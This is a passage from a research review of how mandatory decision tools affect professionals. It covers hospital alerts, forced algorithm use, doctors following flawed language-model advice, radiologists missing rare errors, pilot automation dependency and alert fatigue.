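Hospital software can enforce a rule more directly by refusing to process an order. Clinicians ignore many ordinary drug warnings, especially those they consider unimportant. Brian Strom and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania tested a much stronger warning in a randomized trial, summarized in AHRQ PSNet's *Unintended effects of a computerized physician order entry nearly hard-stop alert* (2016). The alert appeared when a prescriber tried to combine warfarin, a blood thinner, with trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic that can strengthen warfarin's effect and cause dangerous bleeding. It applied a fixed rule about the two drugs and made no prediction about the individual patient.

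The trial ran at two academic medical centers in Philadelphia from August 2006 to February 2007 and included 1,981 clinicians. According to HCPLive's *Do CPOE Alerts Do More Harm Than Good?*, the researchers called the alert a "nearly" hard stop because clinicians in the intervention group could not continue with the order unless they called the pharmacy. The control group received the hospitals' standard practice, which HCPLive describes as a pop-up warning that was easy to override. But the medical blogger doctorrw (2010), in *The CPOE patient safety dogma is gradually coming apart at the seams*, describes it as a call from a pharmacist. If the blogger is right, the trial compared the nearly hard stop with a pharmacist's call rather than with an ordinary pop-up.

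The block had a large effect. A response counted as desired if the prescriber did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. That happened after 111 of 194 alerts in the intervention group (57.2%) and in 20 of 148 cases in the control group (13.5%). Random assignment avoids the selection problem, because prescribers could not choose which cases the alert applied to. This makes the result the clearest evidence here that a stricter requirement changes what professionals do.

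The university's review board stopped the trial after six months because four patients had received treatment late, two of them warfarin and two the antibiotic. Penn Medicine stated that none of them were harmed. But Strom told the Wall Street Journal that the alert "worked extremely well, but putting it in place actually hurt people", according to Fierce Healthcare's *How hard or soft should a computerized physician order entry alert be?*. The statements conflict, unless Strom meant the delay itself and the university meant lasting injury.

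At the control group's rate, prescribers would have abandoned the order after about 26 of the 194 alerts. The block therefore led to roughly 85 more abandoned orders, against four known delays. That looks worthwhile only if most of the abandoned orders were dangerous. The main outcome can't show this, because it recorded only whether the prescriber abandoned the order within ten minutes, not whether the patient avoided a bleed. Some patients need both drugs despite the risk, which a doctor can manage with a lower dose and closer blood tests. For those patients, abandoning the order was the wrong response, even though it counted as the "desired" one.

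The delays also show that harm can occur even when an override is possible. The prescriber could always phone the pharmacy, but on a busy ward the call may be delayed, and the patient goes without the drug until someone makes it. Both hospitals later adopted a system in which the order prompts a pharmacist to call and discuss whether to change the prescription, which puts the extra work on the pharmacist.

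### Forced use at a sales company

The Chinese education company went further than the hospitals by removing the alternative for some of its sales staff. In the spring of 2019, it divided 171 of them into three groups for three weeks. Cao, Hu and colleagues report in *Appendices for "How Forced Intervention Facilitates AI Adoption"* that 59 people could book a teacher only through the algorithm, 53 could book only by hand, and 59 could use either method. The first group's screens did not show the usual list of teachers, so these staff could not compare the algorithm's choice with others or override it.

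The company originally ran the experiment to get around the selection problem. Cao said in CUHK Business School's *Can force adoption solve AI resistance?* that the aim was "to obtain a fair performance evaluation of the AI tool" and that the researchers had not expected a lasting change in behavior. The comparison was fair because the algorithm handled both good and weak leads, and the algorithm performed about as well as the staff. The share of trial lessons that led to a purchase was between 0.3 and 0.6 percentage points higher in the forced group than in the free group, depending on the calculation, a difference that chance could easily explain. The algorithm did save staff the effort of choosing a teacher.

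After the three weeks, everyone could choose again whether to use the algorithm. Over the next month, usage among staff who had been forced to use it was 15.8 percentage points higher than in the free group. Summaries such as Imperial College London's *Why business leaders should force employees to use AI* understate this as an increase of "almost 16%". Staff had used the algorithm for about 21% of bookings beforehand, so 15.8 points is a relative increase of roughly three-quarters. The forced group also used it more for good leads. Thirty of the 171 people left the company during the experiment, but the forced group lost no more than the free group, so skeptics quitting doesn't explain the result.

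The researchers argue that the staff learned the algorithm was useful and did not merely form a habit. In the forced group, those whose sales improved most during the three weeks used the algorithm most afterward, and the free group showed no such pattern. Habit alone should have led everyone in the forced group to keep using it to a similar degree. The researchers suggest that staff had thought poorly of the algorithm because they had seen it only with weak leads, and that the compulsory period corrected their view.

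Another possible explanation is that staff overrated the algorithm. The average purchase rate rose by about 1.6 percentage points in the forced group during the experiment, but it rose by almost the same amount in the free group, so the algorithm explains little of the rise. Staff who did well during the three weeks may have credited the algorithm anyway, in which case their opinion of it was based partly on luck. Both explanations could be true, since a person can drop an unfair prejudice against the tool and still overrate it.

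It is uncertain how far this applies to the professions. The company learned within 17 days whether a family had bought a course, while a judge may wait months to find out whether a defendant came to court, and never learns whether those she kept in jail would have come. The stakes were also lower, since a poor choice of teacher would only lose the company a sale. The algorithm was also about as good as the people using it. If a compulsory trial teaches people what a tool is worth, three weeks with a poor tool should make them use it less, but the study did not test that.

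### Use, compliance and quality

A requirement can get people to use a tool without changing their decisions, and when their decisions do change, they don't always improve.

| Setting and requirement | Use | Compliance | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kentucky judges: see the score, justify a departure | The score became part of every bail decision | The median judge followed the default for 37% of low- and moderate-risk defendants | Slightly more release at first; more missed court dates and pretrial crime |
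| Pilots: obey the advisory | No optional group to compare with | 38% of first orders followed at 8 seconds, 55% at 12 | Correct responses increased vertical distance |
| Prescribers: stop, or call the pharmacy | The alert appeared automatically | Desired response to 57.2% of alerts, against 13.5% under standard practice | Four delayed treatments; benefit to patients not measured |
| Sales staff: book through the algorithm | Total for three weeks, then 15.8 points higher than in the free group | No override possible | No detectable change in sales |

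Stricter rules did not consistently produce more compliance. Of the three groups who could depart from the tool, pilots were under the strictest duty, yet many maneuvered in the wrong direction, while prescribers, who could override the alert with a phone call, gave up most of the orders it flagged. The effort required to depart from the tool seems to have mattered more than the strictness of the rule. A pilot without the autopilot link departs by failing to act, whereas a Kentucky judge had to give a reason and a prescriber had to interrupt the work and call someone. The four settings differ in too many other ways for this to be more than a hypothesis. A proper test would keep the tool and the rule the same and vary only the effort of an override.

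High compliance is also hard to interpret. A prescriber who abandoned an order may have read the warning, thought about the patient and agreed, or may not have wanted to make the call. Both count as the desired response, but only a prescriber who thought about the patient would notice that an alert was wrong.

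## Accepting wrong advice

Professionals sometimes accept wrong advice even when rejecting it would take no extra effort. Automation bias means following wrong automated advice, or missing a problem because the tool did not flag it, when other available evidence suggests the tool is wrong. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* calls these commission errors and omission errors. A doctor makes a commission error by treating a patient for sepsis after a false alert, despite test results that point to another illness. A doctor makes an omission error by sending a septic patient home because no alert appeared, despite the patient's racing pulse and falling blood pressure.

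### Reasonable deference

Anyone who follows a tool that is usually right will sometimes follow it when it is wrong. Suppose a doctor answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly, a tool answers 95 correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree on about 23 questions, and the tool will be right on 19 of those. If the doctor always accepts the tool's answer, she will make 5 mistakes instead of 20, although her own first answer was right in 4 of the 5. Always accepting it is her best policy unless she can recognize those four cases, even though a review of those cases alone would show her abandoning sound judgments for the tool's errors.

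*Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* found a similar pattern among ear specialists and trainees diagnosing ear images. Their first diagnosis differed from the tool's in 499 of 1,300 assessments. They accepted the tool's diagnosis in 395 of these and were right in 379. They rejected it in the other 104 and were right in only 33. Even the professors, who rejected it most often, were right in just 11 of their 26 rejections. Across the study, clinicians corrected 384 of their first mistakes and changed 46 right answers to wrong ones. The tool's diagnosis had differed from theirs in only 13 of those 46, so they abandoned at most 13 right answers because of wrong advice.

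*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) counts a case as over-reliance when the user's first decision was right, the advice was wrong and the user changed the decision. This method requires a record of the first decision, and it can't classify cases where the person and the tool agreed from the start. It would count all four of the imaginary doctor's lost answers as over-reliance.

Following a tool's wrong advice is automation bias, rather than reasonable deference, when the professional had evidence that should have changed the decision. Adam Hart, the nurse in Nevada, had found a dialysis catheter below his patient's collarbone. Even a good average record for the sepsis alert was no reason to ignore a specific danger he could see. If a doctor has only a vague doubt about a tool with a strong record, and she follows it and it turns out to be wrong, she has made a mistake but hasn't shown automation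 bias.

Cases are difficult to judge when the evidence exists but the professional has to look for it. A radiologist can fairly be expected to examine the whole image, while a pilot with seconds to answer a collision warning can check very little. If an employer allows 30 seconds for a review that needs five minutes, the reviewer has too little time to find much of the evidence, and the workflow may be more to blame for the resulting mistakes than the reviewer is.

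Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, asked 105 physicians to imagine treating a rare disease with an unproven drug. Each saw 60 fictitious patients, whom an AI had supposedly labeled as either highly sensitive or less sensitive to the drug. The labels were meaningless, since 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whatever their label. The physicians saw each outcome immediately after deciding whether to treat, but the labels still influenced whom they treated. In another version, the drug had no effect, and the physicians failed to realize this.

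The physicians had good reason to trust the labels at first, because they knew nothing else about the patients. They had less reason to as the outcomes accumulated. But a physician who acts on the labels rarely treats the "less sensitive" patients, and so sees less of the evidence that the drug works on them. Every patient came with a label, although the physicians were free to ignore it.

### A trial of flawed advice from GPT-4o

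*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) tested whether training protects doctors from a language model's mistakes. The 44 physicians in the randomized trial in Pakistan had completed a 20-hour course that included critical evaluation of AI output. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, with optional access to recommendations from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model much weaker than those of late 2026. For half of the physicians, the researchers put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three cases. About 70% of participants in both groups consulted the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician.

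The trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* (2025), sets out the scoring. Physicians earned points for naming three plausible diagnoses, for listing findings for and against them, for their top diagnosis and for proposing next steps. Those given error-free advice averaged 84.9%, and those given flawed advice averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval, 8.3 to 19.7). Their top diagnosis was right 90.5% of the time with error-free advice and 76.1% of the time with flawed advice.

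Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu objected that these results show the effect of wrong information in general. A physician who read the same mistake in a colleague's note might have done just as badly. The registration treats a larger gap between the groups as a sign of stronger automation bias, but both groups had GPT-4o's recommendations, so comparing them can't show whether the source mattered. Testing this would require another group given the same flawed text, labeled as a colleague's opinion. If that group did equally badly, the problem would not be specific to automation.

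The trial also had no group working without advice, so it is hard to say how much harm the errors did. If the averages cover all six cases and the whole gap arose in the three with errors, physicians would have scored about 62% on those three with flawed advice and 85% with good advice. If they would have scored 75% without advice, about 13 points of the gap would be harm from the errors, and about 10 would be the missed benefit of good advice.

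### Is it the machine or the mistake?

Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021), in *Do as AI say*, came closest to the missing comparison. They showed eight chest X-rays to 138 radiologists and 127 physicians trained in internal or emergency medicine. Each X-ray came with advice, which was wrong in two of the eight cases. Human experts wrote all the advice, but the researchers told some participants it came from an AI and others it came from an experienced radiologist. Wrong advice sharply reduced accuracy under both labels, and the label made no significant difference.

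This supports the objection, although the advice predated today's chatbots, which can produce long arguments for a wrong diagnosis. The radiologists rated the advice lower in quality when they thought it came from an AI, but they were no better at rejecting it when it was wrong. About 28% of radiologists and 42% of the other physicians gave a wrong diagnosis every time the advice was wrong. Some of them might have made the same mistakes alone, but the study can't show this because everyone received advice.

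*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* measured how often doctors and a language model independently make the same mistake. Doctors' diagnoses matched the system's wrong suggestions in 56.9% of cases when they could see the suggestions and in 40.4% when the suggestions were hidden. Much of the apparent deference was therefore probably doctors making the same mistake on their own, and chance could explain the remaining difference (P = .09).

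Doctors may check a machine more strictly than a colleague. In Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026), *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, four radiologists reviewed mammograms that either another radiologist or a commercial AI had already read. The odds of correcting a wrong first reading were about twice as high when it came from the AI, mainly because the radiologists dismissed the AI's false alarms. Many of those alarms were for harmless calcium deposits, so the AI's errors may have been easier to spot. The paper lists the tool's maker, Hera-MI, among its affiliations.

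When a safeguard depends on human review, the objection affects the choice of remedy more than the size of the risk. A reviewer who misses a tool's mistake does the same harm whether or not they would also have missed a colleague's. But if people are generally bad at rejecting wrong information, a course on how language models work, like the one the physicians in Pakistan had taken, may not help much.

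### A warning light for wrong answers

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, reported by the same team in June 2026, tested a different remedy. Seventy-two physicians with AI training evaluated six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, a newer model. This time every physician was given recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the cases. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating and a colored traffic light. The rating was an average from three language models of different families.

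The group with the warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This is encouraging, but the true effect could be small. It's also unclear why the warnings helped. They may have led physicians to check the case more carefully, or physicians may have trusted the traffic light instead of ChatGPT. Trusting the light would work only when the three models detected the error, and different language models can make the same mistakes. Adding a group that received a general warning but no rating would help distinguish the two explanations.

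### Radiologists and wrong readings

The best-known experiment on radiologists, now mostly of historical interest, is *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023). It asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. A supposed AI suggested a grade for each. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

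| Radiologists' experience | Graded correctly when the suggestion was right | Graded correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of the mislabeled mammograms wrong. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that the AI was simulated, so the figures can't be applied directly to practice. The initial run of correct suggestions also gave readers a reason to trust the AI. As in the Qazi trial, the study compared good advice with bad advice and had no unaided readings to show how hard the 12 mammograms were.

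In *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), ten readers from England's breast screening program, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms without AI and then read the same 60 six weeks later with Lunit, a real AI product. On the 14 cancers that the AI had failed to mark, median sensitivity fell from 71% unaided to 39% with the tool. This is the clearest evidence of automation bias among these studies, because the readers could usually find those cancers unaided.

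Eye tracking gave only a hint of the cause. On the missed cancers, readers' gaze settled on 0.44 points per second with the AI and 0.47 without it, which seems too small a change to explain the large fall in sensitivity. Readers may also have looked at a suspicious area and then dismissed it because the AI had not marked it. Dismissing such areas would often be reasonable with a tool that misses few cancers, but this one missed 14 of the 40 cancers in the test, which the researchers had deliberately filled with AI errors.

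False alarms had the opposite effect. On the 14 mammograms that the AI wrongly marked, the readers' specificity rose from 21% to 39%. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one normal mammogram on which six of the ten readers saw something suspicious when unaided. Only two readers did after the AI marked it in three places. The marks had suspicion scores of 10% and 35%, and these low scores may have reassured the readers.

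Experience seems to give more protection against false alarms than against omissions. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for bulges in brain arteries, and the AI falsely flagged some scans. Inexperienced readers rated 63.3% of those scans as unremarkable without the AI but only 23.3% with it. Very experienced readers rated 63.3% as unremarkable both with and without it. An experienced reader can inspect a mark and recognize a harmless structure, but when the AI misses a bulge, the reader has to search the whole image to find it.

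Both studies were small. According to Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, the mammogram readers also had limited experience with AI. They might learn the tool's weaknesses over time.

### How often it happens

Researchers studying automation bias include many more tool errors than a good tool would make, because otherwise they would need thousands of cases. Their results are therefore a poor guide to how often automation bias causes harm in practice. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) describes a randomized trial in which the tool's prediction was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings, or 2.3%. Only 12 readings met the trial's strict definition of harm from adopting an AI error, which is 0.2% of all assisted readings but about a tenth of those in which the tool was wrong. Overall, the tool made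 the readers considerably more accurate.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), another pathology study, found a rate of about 7% for automation bias in its purest form. It did not find that time pressure made the bias more frequent, though it may have had too few cases to detect a difference. The errors did seem to be more severe under time pressure.

Results also depend on who takes part. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found that several studies reporting automation bias had used paid online workers, who had little reason to check the advice. Studies in which experts did tasks from their own work found much weaker evidence of the bias or none. However, Taib and colleagues' results for experienced readers suggest that experts can still be susceptible, at least to omission errors.

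### Does a requirement make it worse?

No trial among these studies directly compared required with optional use. In 2021, Gaube and colleagues listed automatic versus on-request advice as a question for future research. The two trials in physicians with AI training let participants choose whether to consult the AI, while the radiology experiments presented its output as part of the task. These trials and experiments differ in too many other ways for a comparison between them to show the effect of requiring AI use.

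There are good reasons to expect wrong advice to do more harm when a tool is required. Roughly 30% of the physicians in the Qazi trial did not consult GPT-4o, so its errors could not mislead them. A rule that made everyone read the recommendations would remove that protection. Staff may also take a requirement as a sign that their employer trusts the tool, and may expect less blame for a mistake if they followed the tool's advice. Having to justify overrides would add to the pressure to agree. A required tool may also give its advice before the professional has formed a view.

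But requiring the tool could also weaken the bias in each case. Optional use may attract the professionals who are most easily swayed and the cases where advice is most likely to sway them, while a requirement adds skeptics and cases where the professional already knows the answer. A requirement also gives everyone more chances to learn where the tool fails, although the physicians in Vinas and colleagues' experiments learned little from 60 patients.

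Both effects could occur together. Suppose a tool gives wrong advice in 100 cases. If doctors choose to open it in 70 and follow the advice in 21, they follow 30% of the wrong advice they see. If a rule makes them open it in all 100 and they follow the advice in 25, the rate falls to 25%, but four more patients receive the wrong treatment. A study that counted only the cases where doctors read the advice would make the requirement look beneficial.

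The type of requirement probably matters too. A duty to respond to every flag might make staff examine flagged cases more closely, but it does not help patients the tool misses. If responding to flags takes staff time away from other patients, omission errors could increase even as commission errors fall.

A trial could test much of this by giving physicians the same cases, with the same deliberate errors in the advice, under different rules. One group would see the advice on request, another would always see it, and a third would also have to justify departing from it. A fourth group would get no advice, to show which mistakes physicians would have made anyway. This design would be harder to use with judges, because bail decisions often have no agreed right answer.

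## Staying alert to rare errors

Experiments on automation bias give people frequent chances to catch a mistake. In daily use, however, someone checking an accurate tool may see hundreds of correct outputs in a row before a wrong one that they need to notice.

### One descent, three ways to miss the error

An Airbus A320 crashed on its approach to Strasbourg in 1992. According to a presentation by SA Technologies, the crew may have entered a descent rate of 3,300 feet per minute when they meant to enter a descent angle of 3.3 degrees. At a ground speed of 140 knots, that angle gives a descent rate of about 800 feet per minute, so the aircraft would have descended about four times as fast as intended.

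Suppose another crew makes the same slip and the autopilot carries out the instruction exactly. The instruments show the fast descent, but the pilot monitoring them could still miss it. After a long, quiet flight, the pilot may look at the numbers without taking them in, which is a failure of vigilance, or sustained attention to rare events that call for action. A wide-awake pilot may be busy with the radio and not look at all, because every earlier descent went as planned. This is an example of complacency, which means checking an automated system less than its real error rate warrants. A pilot who does look may believe the autopilot is holding an angle and lose time working out what it is really doing. This pilot is out of the loop, meaning they no longer know the current state of the task.

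Rest would help the tired pilot but not the busy one, and a clearer display of the autopilot's mode would mainly help the confused one. The problems can also combine, since a pilot who hasn't checked the autopilot for five minutes has probably lost track of what it is doing.

### Attention during a long search

According to Bainbridge, people can watch effectively for only about half an hour. Classic vigilance experiments use signals that appear briefly, so a moment's inattention is enough to miss one. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that radiologists and baggage screeners, by contrast, examine images that stay on the screen until the viewer moves on. A judge can similarly take time over a file, but a pilot often has to catch a signal before it disappears.

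Attention can drift even when the image stays in view. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, analyzed results from 60 members of the public who looked for a letter T among Ls on 1,420 screens each. The T appeared on 10% of the screens for some participants and on 50% for others. After one in four screens, participants reported whether they had been thinking about the task. They missed more Ts when the letter was rare, and in most of the analyses mind wandering accounted for most of this effect. The experiment could not control whose mind wandered, so the link may be only partly causal. Even at 10%, the T was also far more common than a good tool's errors.

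### Why people miss rare targets

The psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and his colleagues showed in the laboratory that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) tested whether this also happens to specialists at work. Over nine months, the researchers slipped 100 mammograms into the normal workload of 14 radiologists at an urban hospital. Half showed cancer, but the mammograms were added so slowly that cancers rose only from about 0.3% to 1% of the workload. None of the radiologists reported recognizing an inserted case, and they missed 30% of the inserted cancers.

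Six of the radiologists later read all 100 mammograms, half of which showed cancer, in a session of about three hours. On average, they missed 12% of the cancers. The 15 cancers missed at work were visible, since all six readers now found the same seven and at least one reader found each of the other eight.

The two settings differed in more than the frequency of cancer. The readers knew that the second session was an experiment, and only one radiologist had read each image at work. But radiologists seem unlikely to try harder in a test than with what seemed to be real patients. The images carried marks from computer-aided detection, an older kind of decision tool. The experiment didn't measure the tool's influence or compare required with optional use.

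*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications to find out what changes when targets become rare. There was a large shift in people's decision threshold, the amount of evidence they need before they report a target (a standardized difference of 1.80). Their ability to tell targets from harmless items changed so little that the difference could be due to chance (0.13). Professionals did not differ reliably from novices.

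The effect was larger in experiments that told people after every answer whether they were right. When targets are rare, most of that feedback confirms that there was no target, which strengthens people's expectation that there won't be one next time. Few professionals get such immediate feedback, so laboratory studies may exaggerate the problem. Smaller studies also tended to report larger effects, which may mean that journals favored striking results.

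Rarity also affects how long people search before giving up. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) found that people respond faster when targets are rare, and that many of their misses are hasty responses they can correct. This suggests that software should at least let a reviewer reopen the last case, although that would not help someone who never suspected a mistake.

A particular mistake can be rarer than a tool's overall error rate suggests. In a game where players searched for 78 kinds of illegal item, 30 kinds each appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players spotted these 27% of the time, compared with 92% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. A doctor might similarly learn to catch a tool's usual mistake and still miss one that she has never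 seen. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* notes that researchers have found this tendency to miss rare items hard to reduce. That is one reason for interest in seeded errors, which are known mistakes placed among real cases.

### Sixty errors a year

Suppose a tool errs once in 200 cases and a reviewer checks 50 cases a day for 240 days a year. That makes 12,000 cases and 60 errors a year, or about one error every four working days. A reviewer who detects 80% of the errors misses 12 a year, and one who detects 40% misses 36. If errors occur at random, the gaps between them will be uneven, and any given ten working days will have about an 8% chance of containing none.

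A reviewer could go from detecting 80% of errors to 40% without losing any skill, simply by becoming more reluctant to object. Suppose that at 80% detection she also rejects 2% of correct outputs, or about 239 a year. The standard model of such decisions assumes that the apparent evidence of an error follows a bell curve for both correct and incorrect outputs. Under that model, her needless rejections would fall to about 10 a year at 40% detection.

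| Over one year | More willing to object | Less willing to object |
|---|---|---|
| Errors caught, out of 60 | 48 | 24 |
| Errors missed | 12 | 36 |
| Correct outputs rejected, out of 11,940 | 239 | 10 |
| Share of rejections that are right | 17% | 71% |

A manager who looked only at her rejections would think her judgment had improved, because most of them would now be right. The 24 extra errors would not show up unless someone later discovered the harm.

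A better tool can make up for a less attentive reviewer. A tool that errs once in 1,000 cases makes 12 errors a year, so even a reviewer who catches none lets through no more errors than the careful reviewer of the first tool. An employer might reasonably accept that result but could not count the reviewer as a safeguard. If a software update made the tool much worse, a reviewer who had stopped looking would be unlikely to notice.

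### When other tasks compete for attention

The calculation assumes the reviewer looks at every case. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, studied what happens when people have other work to do. In two experiments, 40 people used a computer flight simulation for four 30-minute sessions. In the main task, they steered and managed the fuel by hand while automation monitored the aircraft's systems. After about 20 minutes, people detected far fewer of the automation's failures if its reliability stayed constant than if it alternated between high and low every ten minutes.

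When monitoring was their only task, participants detected failures very efficiently, whatever the pattern of reliability. They could therefore sustain attention for the length of a session. When they had other tasks to do, those whose automation had constant reliability seem to have shifted their attention elsewhere.

*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) gives more detail on an experiment of the same design with 24 adults. Each ten-minute block contained 16 faults, such as a gauge drifting out of range. The automation caught 14 of them (87.5%) in every block for some participants, nine (56.25%) in every block for others, and alternated between the two for the rest. When the automation missed a fault, the participant had ten seconds to respond before the fault cleared by itself.

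The group with alternating reliability was soon catching more than 80% of the missed faults, while detection in the constant groups stayed low, whether their automation missed two faults per block or seven, with no significant difference between the two. The researchers suggest that people form an early opinion of a machine that behaves consistently and then stop revising it. When the automation stopped working altogether for the last 20 minutes, the constant groups improved but never caught up with the alternating group.

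Ignoring automation that misses seven faults in 16 is complacency. The researchers had told participants to supervise the automation because it was not completely reliable, but had also told them to focus on steering and fuel. No group could choose to monitor the gauges themselves instead of using the automation, so the experiment can't show the effect of making its use compulsory. The automation was also far less reliable than a modern autopilot.

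People often automate a task to free their attention for other work. In another experiment from the 1992 report, automating one task improved people's performance on others. They noticed only 25% to 50% of the small deviations in the automated task, depending on the task, but showed no lasting loss when they took it back after ten minutes. The harm from complacency therefore has to be weighed against what people achieve with the attention they free. For example, a nurse who stops double-checking a reliable monitor may spend the time with a patient.

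### Taking over after a failure

After noticing a failure, a person still has to decide what to do. In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) had people do a navigation task with the help of an expert system, software that applies rules drawn from human expertise. When the system failed, people with a poorer grasp of the situation took longer to decide.

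The researchers thought the most likely cause was a shift from active to passive thinking. Someone watching software plan a route can follow along without considering where they are or what could go wrong, which they would have to do if they planned it themselves. The amount of control people kept over the task strongly affected how much awareness they lost. A follow-up, *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), examined ways for a person and a computer to share a task so that the person stays involved.

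The result concerns delay, which matters more to some professionals than others. A few extra seconds could be disastrous for a pilot close to the ground, whereas a judge has time to reread the file. In every setting, though, a professional who feels out of touch can do the next case by hand if the tool is optional, but may not be allowed to if it is required.

### Automation dependency

Aviation uses the term "automation dependency" for part of this problem. It covers pilots who accept what the automation does without adequately checking that it matches what they expect. Airlines expect pilots to use automation, so relying on it is not a problem in itself. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, published a study of automation in 2024 as Circular 361. IATA reports that the circular describes automation dependency as a continuing global safety issue,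 based on accident and incident data, policy reviews and research.

Nobody can measure automation dependency directly, so investigators have to infer it. One sign is that pilots monitor speed or altitude poorly because they trust the automation too much. Policies that require automation without encouraging manual flight can contribute to dependency. Dependency can make pilots reluctant to fly by hand because they believe their skills have faded.

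An investigator can establish that a crew failed to monitor its speed, but tiredness or a heavy workload could explain the failure just as well as trust in the automation. If a study counts mandatory automation as a sign of dependency, it can't then show that mandates cause dependency. A fairer test would compare how well pilots monitor the same type of aircraft at airlines with different automation policies, without using the policy itself as part of the measure.

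Written policy may not capture all the pressure on pilots either. Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025) reports on a survey of about two dozen airlines. Some respondents said that many airlines discourage or even prohibit manual flying in normal service, and one also said that pilots fear their airline's flight data monitoring will flag any deviation. These are individual comments, so they don't show how common such pressure is.

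IATA counts 270 fatal accidents from 2005 to 2025, including 35 since 2020. Common contributing errors include failure to follow procedures, poor manual handling and wrong automation settings, but these categories don't show how often a crew had stopped checking because it trusted the automation. Fatal accidents have become rarer, both in number and per flight, so any harm from dependence on automation has not outweighed other improvements in safety, including those from automation itself.

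### Too many alerts

People can also develop alert fatigue, which means they dismiss a tool's alerts without giving them enough attention because there are too many or most are irrelevant. Medication warnings in hospitals, which typically apply fixed rules, are the best-known example.

*Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) reviewed 44 studies of drug interaction alerts. Clinicians overrode 79.8% of the alerts on average (95% confidence interval, 73.0% to 86.7%), and rates in individual studies ranged from 55.4% to 95.7%. The share of inappropriate overrides ranged from 3.2% to more than 90%. Only five of the studies examined patient outcomes.

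A high override rate does not prove that clinicians are ignoring useful warnings. Suppose 20 of 100 alerts matter. Doctors who read every alert and override only the 80 irrelevant ones have an override rate of 80%. Doctors who override 80 alerts at random have the same rate, but they would miss about 16 of the 20 that matter. To distinguish the two groups, someone has to judge whether each override was appropriate.

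In *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026) examined 22 systematic reviews and found only one that defined a measure of alert fatigue. That measure was the number of alerts, which shows how many alerts clinicians were exposed to but not how they responded. Only three of the reviews reported whether overrides were appropriate. Ray and colleagues recommend recording how often clinicians respond appropriately to alerts when a system is new, then looking for a significant and lasting fall in that rate. Such a fall would resemble the decline in attention that vigilance researchers look for over a period of monitoring.

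People may learn to dismiss mandatory alerts through repetition. Each alert interrupts the doctor's work until the doctor clicks to remove it. Usually the alert is irrelevant and nothing bad follows, so the doctor learns that clicking is a safe way to get back to the patient. After enough repetitions, the doctor can end up clicking before reading. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes this as a form of automatism, which also causes clinicians to overlook the alerts that could prevent harm. A warning at the edge of the screen would not create the same habit, because the doctor could ignore it without clicking, but an important warning might then go unseen.

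Physicians' accounts support this explanation. More than half of those surveyed for *Physicians' Perspectives on Prescription Alerts* said they occasionally delete alerts without reading them thoroughly. A clinician at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, interviewed for *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support*, said of the sepsis flag, "I don't think I've ever caught new sepsis because of it." Another said that false alarms were tolerable for more serious problems. This suggests that clinicians object mainly to interruptions that aren't worthwhile.

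Asking for a reason does not guarantee more thought. *Evaluation of overridden drug utilization review (DUR) alerts* counted 93,010 alerts that 73 pharmacists at an outpatient pharmacy overrode in the last three months of 2024. If they all worked full time, each overrode about 20 alerts per working day on average. The software offered four buttons for overriding an alert, and pharmacists chose "Clinician Reviewed" 89.4% of the time. All the overridden drug interaction alerts concerned severe, contraindicated combinations, but pharmacists wrote an explanation for only 1.2% of them. The pharmacists may have had good reasons for many of these overrides, but the records don't show them.

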